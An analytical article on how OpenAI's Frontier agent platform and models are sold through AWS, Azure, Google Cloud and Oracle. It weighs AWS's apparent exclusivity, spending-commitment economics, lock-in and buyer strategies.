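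AWS wants to make these agents cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Its chief AI and technology officer, Matt Wood, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*, that he expects companies to run many small, specialised agents, perhaps one for each customer or transaction, and to pay only while an agent is working. The airline could then give every refund its own agent, which would cost very little while it waited for the manager. Wood was describing a goal and gave no prices.

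### Is it the Stateful Runtime Environment?

Managed Agents is almost certainly the Stateful Runtime Environment under a new name. The Decoder reports that they are the same product, and Sam Altman used the runtime's initials for the new service in the Stratechery interview. OpenAI and Amazon have not formally confirmed this, since neither used the February name when announcing Managed Agents.

Managed Agents also covers all four kinds of "working context" that OpenAI promised in February, including memory and permissions. According to Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership*, the companies had planned to integrate the runtime into AgentCore. AgentCore now provides the default environment for Managed Agents.

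In the interview, Altman was unsure whether an agent should use an employee's account or have its own. Managed Agents gives each agent its own identity.

The service may still fall short of what OpenAI and AWS intended. In late September Wood spoke of an "ongoing engineering project" to build a "next-generation harness for fully managed agents". The preview could be an early version of that system. OpenAI and Amazon had said in February that the runtime would launch within a few months, but they met that promise only for selected customers, who could try it from April. Managed Agents was still not generally available more than nine months after the first announcement.

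### How much of Frontier AWS customers can already get

Managed Agents helps developers build agents with OpenAI's models, while Frontier, a separate product, is meant to oversee all of a company's agents, whoever made them.

AWS's own software covers some of that difference. AgentCore works with any model, and Amazon says that it and Managed Agents will help customers enforce permissions and find, monitor and evaluate their agents. These are among Frontier's main functions. Managed Agents has no obvious equivalent of Business Context, the part of Frontier that links a company's scattered records into a shared account of what they mean. Customers can connect their agents to AWS's data services or get some of that context from another supplier. Joe Inzerillo, a Salesforce executive quoted by AWS, suggests combining Managed Agents with the customer data and workflows in Salesforce.

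AWS customers can also get several parts of the original Frontier bundle separately. By December 2026, AWS was selling ChatGPT Enterprise and previewing a service for building agents, and its engineers were working with OpenAI's at customers' sites. A customer would still have to combine these parts, and would not get the single view of all its agents that Frontier provides.

This overlap gives AWS less reason to release Frontier quickly. It can't fully explain the delay, because AWS already had AgentCore when it got the right to distribute Frontier. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was still offering Frontier to only a limited set of customers, so AWS could hardly sell it widely yet.

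### Google Cloud and Oracle

On 21 October OpenAI and Google announced that Google Cloud would sell OpenAI's models and Codex. Customers will also be able to use the models in Google's own products, such as Gemini Agent and the programming environment Antigravity (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Google planned general availability within weeks, but on 20 November Haranas quoted OpenAI's partnerships chief, Colleen Kapase, as saying that the work with Google was just starting, "with a few pilots with a few customers".

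Oracle's American customers can buy access to the OpenAI API, Codex and ChatGPT Work through Oracle's marketplace. They can pay with Oracle Universal Credits, which they may already have bought for other Oracle services.

AWS therefore had OpenAI's leading models for almost six months before Google announced a similar deal. The February agreement gave AWS exclusivity only over Frontier, so that lead did not come from any disclosed exclusive right. By late November, OpenAI had made most of its other major products available through at least one of AWS's rivals.

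Google and Oracle do not appear to have offered Frontier. This is only weak evidence that AWS's exclusive right is still in force, because AWS does not appear to have offered Frontier either.

Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that once every cloud has the best models, the advantage will go to whoever best handles "a company's data, governance, and costs". If Leone is right, software that manages agents could matter more to cloud providers than access to any particular model. An exclusive right to distribute Frontier would then be worth having if customers preferred Frontier to the cloud providers' own equivalents.

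### Does AWS still have the exclusive right?

The April amendment let OpenAI offer "all its products" on any cloud, as quoted in Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), but did not change OpenAI's promise to Amazon. The amendment also requires OpenAI's products to ship first on Azure, which conflicts with that promise only if "ship" means "sell".

The way OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise suggests that "ship" only means "run", and Frontier ran on Azure from the beginning. If OpenAI had to sell each product through Microsoft first, Microsoft should have sold ChatGPT Enterprise before AWS did. Haranas lists OpenAI's marketplace offers on AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle but none on Microsoft's, but the article was about those three companies, so the list may be incomplete.

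Managed Agents is harder to reconcile with the rule. It runs entirely inside AWS, so it can't have shipped first on Azure in either sense. The rule may not cover products that OpenAI develops with another company, or Microsoft may have agreed to an exception. Microsoft probably knew about the service, since the preview opened the day after the amendment. The Next Web describes the rule as applying to OpenAI's models, which would exempt both Managed Agents and Frontier, but the published term refers to products.

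Azure's head start may be short even for models. Altman said at re:Invent that OpenAI aimed to release its cybersecurity models on Bedrock the same day as on its own service (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*). Azure could then have them more than a few hours before Bedrock only if Microsoft's customers received them before OpenAI's own.

**Microsoft might not count as a third party.** AWS's right would then exclude Google, Oracle and other cloud providers but not Microsoft, which could sell Frontier on Azure even if "ship" does mean "sell". The best argument for this reading is that Azure is already part of OpenAI's own sales. Both VentureBeat and *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* say that customers who buy Frontier directly from OpenAI use it on Azure. The lawyers might have written "third-party" to distinguish AWS from that arrangement.

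But OpenAI is the seller in those sales, and Microsoft only supplies the computers. Microsoft would become a separate distributor if it sold Frontier itself, but there is no sign that it has tried to. Microsoft probably counts as a third party, since VentureBeat called Azure the "exclusive third-party cloud provider" of OpenAI's stateless APIs, and Amazon's investment letter treats Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI and not an affiliate.

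There is no visible reason for Amazon to have privately given up its exclusivity on Frontier in exchange for getting OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Microsoft's concession made the April launch of those models possible, and OpenAI later gave Google much the same models. However, Amazon might have cared less about Frontier once it had the models it wanted, and a private change to the deal would help to explain why the companies stopped mentioning Frontier in their joint announcements.

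AWS most likely still has the exclusive right but has not used it. Only the companies could confirm this. The clearest public sign that the right had ended would be Google, Oracle or Microsoft offering Frontier.

AWS might also have sold Frontier without announcing it. Software makers can negotiate private offers in AWS Marketplace that other customers cannot see, and OpenAI seems to negotiate Frontier deals individually. So the lack of a public listing is weaker evidence that AWS has made no sales than it would be for a product with a standard price. Still, the fact that no customer has come forward suggests there have been none, because OpenAI and Amazon would both have had good reason to publicise the first sale.

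OpenAI is the seller of GPT-5.6 Sol in AWS Marketplace, according to AWS's listing, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*. AWS says a similar listing for GPT-5.5 offers access, billing and use of committed spend through Bedrock. If the companies sold Frontier the same way, AWS would be closer to a marketplace operator than a reseller.

### How many customers have used OpenAI through AWS

OpenAI and Amazon have not published sales figures for OpenAI's products on AWS. Fried noted in October that neither company had quantified the extra business, and they gave no figure at re:Invent. OpenAI wrote on 1 December that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock.

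OpenAI did not say whether it was measuring revenue, customers or the amount of text processed. It also didn't say whether it was comparing the same six months for every provider or each provider's first six months on Bedrock. These details matter because a new seller can grow quickly from a small base. Suppose a newcomer's sales rise from $1 million to $10 million while a rival's rise from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The newcomer has grown much faster, but the rival has added more than 50 times as much revenue. OpenAI's claim could therefore be true even if its sales on Bedrock were modest.

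The claim would be more impressive if OpenAI meant each provider's first six months, because every provider would have started from a similar position. But Bedrock has far more customers ready to buy AI now than when the first providers joined, so a provider that joined later would still have had an easier start.

AWS's overall results are a poor measure of its sales of OpenAI's models. Its revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 37% from a year earlier, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, according to Haranas. But OpenAI's leading models were on general sale for only the last month of that quarter, so they are unlikely to explain much of the increase. AWS's revenue also includes OpenAI's own payments for computing.

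Altman told the re:Invent audience that OpenAI had expected a lot of demand but "didn't anticipate it was going to be this much". Kapase said OpenAI's business was growing with both AWS and Oracle. Both were promoting the partnership, so their comments are weak evidence of its size.

The named customers are better evidence that large companies are using the models. Mzekandaba lists AlphaSense, Amgen, Autodesk, Box and JPMorgan Chase among those running OpenAI workloads on Bedrock. AlphaSense, which makes research software for investors, says its agent can answer an investment banking team's question with a complete memo, including citations. JPMorgan Chase is using the cybersecurity models to test its own defences. In June Autodesk said only that its teams were "evaluating" the models, so it may have since moved from trials to regular use.

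Some of this business may have come from companies that already used OpenAI through Microsoft. Jay Modh, who runs an AWS partner firm, told Haranas that most adoption so far had come through Microsoft's Copilot products. These companies have set rules for using OpenAI's technology, and Modh expects them to apply the same rules on AWS. That would make it easier for AWS to win customers, but some of its sales would then replace Microsoft's and add little to OpenAI's total sales.

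None of the companies Mzekandaba lists is publicly known to use Frontier through AWS. Box endorsed Managed Agents when the preview opened in April, and Salesforce has endorsed it too, but neither reported results from using it. OpenAI and AWS have not disclosed how many customers have tried Managed Agents.

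## What the arrangement means for a company buying Frontier

A company that wants Frontier in December 2026 will probably have to buy it from OpenAI, since there is no public sign that AWS has started selling it. Even if AWS does, the company can't infer much about the product from who sells it. AWS might bill for software that runs on Azure under a contract with OpenAI, or it might run a version of Frontier on its own machines. The two arrangements would need different security reviews and could differ in cost by millions of dollars. A buyer should therefore ask separately about the contract, billing, hosting, data, controls and support.

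### The routes compared

The last two columns cover OpenAI's models without Frontier, so the customer would need other software to manage its agents. "Inferred" marks an answer that the companies have not confirmed for that route.

| | Frontier from OpenAI | Frontier through AWS | OpenAI models on Azure | OpenAI models on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | OpenAI | OpenAI, or AWS as reseller (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | OpenAI or Google (inferred) |
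| Bill | OpenAI (inferred) | AWS (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | Google |
| Where the model runs | Mostly Azure (inferred) | Azure or AWS (inferred) | Azure | Google Cloud (inferred) |
| Data and agent memory | Source data stay in the customer's systems; memory is probably wherever the customer chooses to store Frontier's data (inferred) | Same as from OpenAI (inferred) | Wherever the customer's agent software keeps them (inferred) | Wherever the customer's agent software keeps them (inferred) |
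| Identity and audit | Frontier's own controls | Frontier's own, perhaps alongside AWS's (inferred) | Azure's (inferred) | Google Cloud's (inferred) |
| Support | OpenAI and its Deployment Company | OpenAI, perhaps with AWS (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | Google, perhaps with OpenAI (inferred) |

The closest precedent for buying Frontier through AWS is buying OpenAI's models on Bedrock. AWS's marketplace listing for one of those models, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, names OpenAI as the seller. The customer accepts OpenAI's licence terms and pays through its AWS bill. OpenAI supports the product, AWS supports the infrastructure, and there are no refunds. Frontier's terms could be quite different, because Terra is a model that runs on AWS at a fixed price per token, while Frontier comes with engineers and probably a negotiated price.

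Amazon says that nobody trains models on the data customers send to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, and that customers don't have to share data with OpenAI. It has made no such promises about Frontier, which OpenAI's engineers work inside the customer's organisation to install. OpenAI's launch post describes a "feedback loop" in which its researchers also learn from deployments how the models need to change. That doesn't mean OpenAI trains on customers' records, but a bank should ask exactly what information OpenAI's engineers take back.

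OpenAI has said that buying its models and Codex through AWS makes procurement and security review easier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI brings frontier AI to existing AWS environments*. With Frontier, billing through AWS would make procurement easier wherever the software ran, but the bank's security staff could reuse their approval of AWS only for the parts that ran on AWS.

Frontier also has its own system of identities and logs, which OpenAI says is aligned with security standards such as SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. An agent that needed data on AWS would presumably have to satisfy both Frontier's permissions and AWS's. The bank's staff would then have two sets of rules to keep consistent and two logs to read after an incident.

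### When buying through AWS saves money

Suppose a firm has committed to spend $100 million on AWS and wants $12 million of agent services. It must pay the full $100 million even if it uses less. The table shows how much it would pay in total, assuming AWS and OpenAI charge the same price.

| AWS usage without the agent services | Does the purchase count toward the commitment? | Total if bought through AWS | Total if bought from OpenAI |
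|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | Yes, in full | $100 million | $112 million |
| $95 million | Yes, in full | $107 million | $112 million |
| $100 million | Yes, in full | $112 million | $112 million |
| $70 million | No | $112 million | $112 million |

In the first case, the firm would otherwise have wasted $30 million, so the agent services cost it nothing extra. OpenAI could match that only by giving the services away. In the last two cases, even a 1% discount from OpenAI would make buying direct cheaper.

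Many firms may have committed to spend more on AWS than they will use. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, reviewed 30 AWS commitments and found that 21 were higher than a conservative estimate of the customer's usage. Actual usage may exceed that estimate, so fewer than 21 may end up with a shortfall. Firms that ask a consultancy to review their contracts may also be more likely than others to have overcommitted.

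The benefit may not last beyond the current contract. A firm that regularly overcommits could negotiate a smaller commitment next time, leaving no unused money to spend on agents. If it instead included the $12 million in its next commitment, it would have promised AWS money for a product it might want to stop using.

### What counts toward an AWS commitment

Since 1 May 2025, software sold in AWS Marketplace has had to run entirely on AWS to count toward a buyer's AWS spending commitment. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the marketplace, told CIO Dive that "you must run 100% on AWS". At the same time, AWS opened the marketplace to software hosted elsewhere, so a product can appear on the AWS bill without reducing the commitment. AWS puts a "Deployed on AWS" badge on products that meet the requirement (AWS, 2025).

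This rule could remove the main financial reason to buy Frontier through AWS. If Azure still hosts Frontier and AWS makes no exception, the hypothetical firm would pay $112 million whichever seller it chose. OpenAI has been free to host the platform elsewhere since April, and a version that ran entirely on AWS could qualify.

| OpenAI product | Does it count toward an AWS commitment? |
|---|---|
| Models on Bedrock | Yes, according to Amazon |
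| Codex, using models on Bedrock | Yes, for eligible customers |
| ChatGPT Enterprise in AWS Marketplace | Only "eligible" spending |
| Bedrock Managed Agents | Probably, because it runs entirely on AWS (inferred) |
| Frontier | Not disclosed; probably not while Azure hosts it (inferred) |

OpenAI advertises that eligible spending on ChatGPT Enterprise counts, even though it seems to run a single service for all its customers on several companies' machines. Perhaps the part that AWS customers use runs entirely on AWS, or AWS may have made an exception. If so, AWS could make one for Frontier too. A buyer should get written confirmation of whether spending on Frontier counts before it signs.

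Eligible purchases generally count toward the commitment at full price until marketplace software makes up 25% of it, according to nOps, which sells tools for managing cloud costs. Redress Compliance also gives a cap of roughly 25% and says customers can negotiate it up to 30% or 35%.

The invented firm's cap would be $25 million, enough to cover a $12 million purchase. But if $20 million of its expected $70 million were already marketplace software, only $5 million of the new purchase would count, and the firm would spend $107 million in total instead of $100 million. AWS does not appear to have said whether the cap applies to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, which OpenAI sells through marketplace listings.

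Engineers' fees could also be a problem. According to nOps, professional services generally did not count under the rules before May 2025. If that is still true and $4 million of the firm's $12 million paid for engineers, only the other $8 million could count, bringing the total to $104 million.

AWS usually doesn't apply a customer's negotiated discount to Marketplace software. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, says AWS bills this software at the vendor's price. It has seen negotiated discounts of 5% to 20% on AWS's own services, but these may not reduce the price of Frontier.

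OpenAI's model prices are a poor guide to what Frontier costs. AWS lists Terra at $4.40 for input and $19.80 for output on long texts, presumably per million tokens. At those rates, processing the airline refund with 10,000 input tokens and perhaps 1,000 output tokens would cost about six cents. Twelve million dollars would cover processing nearly 190 million such refunds. Some agents use far more tokens, but a company that pays millions for Frontier is probably paying mostly for the platform and the people who install it.

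### Four layers of lock-in

Lock-in is the cost and difficulty of leaving a supplier after a company has built its work around that supplier's product. With Frontier, it can come from the model, the agent platform, the stored memory and business context, or the cloud. For example, any of these could make it hard for an airline to leave after using Frontier to handle refunds for two years.

The model may be the easiest part to replace. The airline would have to test its refund instructions on the new model and rewrite those that no longer worked. It might be able to change models without leaving Frontier, but launch reports differed on this. *Management for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes an interface that works regardless of the models involved, while VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would open Frontier to other companies' models. OpenAI has promised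 to support agents from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but a platform can accept a finished agent from Anthropic without letting the airline put an Anthropic model inside an agent it built on Frontier.

Replacing the agent platform would take more work. The airline would have to recreate each agent's identity and permissions, and the tests of how well it handles refunds. The airline could reuse some connections to its booking and payment systems if they followed a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol.

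The stored memory and business context would probably be hardest to move. The airline's bookings would stay in its own database, but Frontier would hold the agents' memories of past cases and the map of how records in different systems relate. OpenAI advertises this "durable institutional memory" as a benefit, and it is one, but each year the airline would also have more to lose by leaving. OpenAI does not appear to have published a way to export the memories and the map in a form another platform could use.

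Lock-in at the cloud layer comes from data, permissions and programs that depend on one provider's services. A company can have a lot of it before it buys any AI. Frontier need not add much, since it can connect to data in its existing location.

### Open standards and the analysts' warning

OpenAI says Frontier's open standards mean "no new formats and no abandoning agents or applications you've already deployed". Both promises are about joining Frontier, but the standards also help a customer leave, because it can keep its connections and any agents it built elsewhere. However, a standard for connecting an agent to a booking system doesn't transfer what the agent has learned about refunds. The claim of openness is therefore credible for connections but largely untested for memory and business context.

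Scott Bickley of Info-Tech took the opposite view, telling Network World in March that Frontier was tied to OpenAI's architecture. He said the Amazon deal created "additional lock-in layers" through data stored in AWS and proprietary software for directing agents. As agents took over important processes, he said, a customer's workflows could become "distinctly tied" to AWS and "difficult to migrate".

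Bickley is probably right that companies will find it hard to move these workflows, but whether AWS is the cause depends on which product they buy. If AWS only sold the Azure-hosted version of Frontier, a customer could switch to buying from OpenAI and keep the same agents, memories and permissions, so it would be locked in mostly to OpenAI. If AWS ran its own version of Frontier and tied it closely to Bedrock, Bickley's warning would apply in full.

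The warning already applies to Bedrock Managed Agents, which runs entirely inside AWS, though memory may be easier to get out than Bickley suggests. The memory service in AgentCore, the underlying AWS platform, can send its records to ordinary AWS storage, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports cross-account access* (2026), and the airline could copy them from there. But AWS policies control who can read and write those memories, so the airline would have to recreate the access rules on its new platform. It would also have to get the new agents to use the old records. It could keep the Codex harness, which is open source.

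A firm whose unused cloud commitment is with Google or Microsoft cannot spend it on Frontier, at least under the terms announced in February. If the invented firm had its $100 million commitment with Google, it would pay $112 million, which is $12 million more than if Google could sell Frontier and count the purchase in full toward the commitment. Exclusivity would cost the firm this extra $12 million even if it moved none of its data or agents to AWS. It also prevents the cloud providers from competing to offer better terms on Frontier.

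OpenAI also sells Frontier directly, which removes most of the other risks. No company has to become an AWS customer to get Frontier, and a company that falls out with AWS can presumably buy from OpenAI instead. But OpenAI controls the product whichever company sells it, so buying directly doesn't reduce lock-in to Frontier itself.

### How much to commit

On the day Frontier launched, Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advised companies to examine Frontier's data, governance and workflow integration closely before making "strategic bets". This advice is still sensible, because OpenAI has published little about any of them since. Bickley told early adopters to proceed with caution. The April amendment removed most of the legal risk from Microsoft but did not address lock-in.

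Tatyana Mamut, who runs the agent-monitoring company Wayfound, told VentureBeat that "nobody is signing multi-year contracts anymore" for AI because buyers want to be able to switch. That is surely an exaggeration, and Mamut's company benefits when customers use several suppliers. But the advice to keep the first contract short makes sense for Frontier because the platform has no published price and few public results.

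A company with a multi-year AWS commitment can still switch model providers. It has promised to spend money with AWS, not with OpenAI, so it could replace OpenAI's models on Bedrock with Anthropic's and still use up its commitment. The company would depend more on AWS and less on OpenAI.

Using several suppliers also causes problems. Fidji Simo of OpenAI said that when she was chief executive of Instacart, the grocery delivery company, her teams assessed hundreds of software vendors. They then spent months integrating each tool they chose, and the tools still didn't work together, according to Goldman. Simo was promoting Frontier, but many large companies have had the same trouble. A company with agents from five suppliers could reasonably accept some lock-in to manage them all in one place. It should ask for the right to export its agents' memories, business context and test results while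 OpenAI is still trying to win the sale.

### Three buyers

A company mainly on AWS should first decide whether it needs Frontier. If it wants agents for a few specific jobs and is happy with OpenAI's models, Managed Agents keeps the data and the model inside AWS, although the service is still in preview. If it has dozens of agents from different suppliers, it has a better reason to want Frontier and should compare it with AgentCore.

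AWS's sales staff may not be neutral about that comparison. Hinchcliffe (2026) concluded in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, based on AWS's December conference, that AWS wants to govern agents' work as well as supply the computing. The customer would probably have to buy Frontier from OpenAI for now, but could ask for a right to move the contract to AWS Marketplace later. That right would be worth paying for only if the customer expected to fall short of its AWS commitment and AWS confirmed that Frontier would count toward it.

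**A company mainly on Azure** can already use OpenAI's models there, and The Next Web says Azure has the deepest integration with Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software. If most of the work the company wants to automate is in email, documents and spreadsheets, Microsoft's own agents may be enough.

A company with an Azure commitment that wants Frontier should buy it from OpenAI. The platform would probably run on Azure, which might make the security review easier, but the company would pay OpenAI, so the spending would probably not count toward its Azure commitment. Buying through AWS would add another supplier, with no obvious benefit unless the company also had an unused AWS commitment. TechRepublic's *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License* reports that some companies moved from AWS to Azure to get OpenAI's models. They no longer need Azure for that,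 but would have to pay for a second move if they returned to AWS.

**A company on Google Cloud** is in the most awkward position. According to Haranas, once Google's pilots end, it should be able to buy OpenAI's models there and pay from its existing commitment, with everything on one invoice. Mike Leone of Moor Insights & Strategy told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without having to move their data, and buying them through Google seems to allow that.

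The company would have to buy Frontier from OpenAI and connect it to the data on Google Cloud. It might still be able to use some of its Google spending commitment by building its own agents on Google Cloud. It would then pay Google for the agents' computing and model calls, and OpenAI only for managing the agents. OpenAI has not said whether it would charge less for Frontier in that case, so the company should ask it to price the platform separately from the model usage and the engineers.
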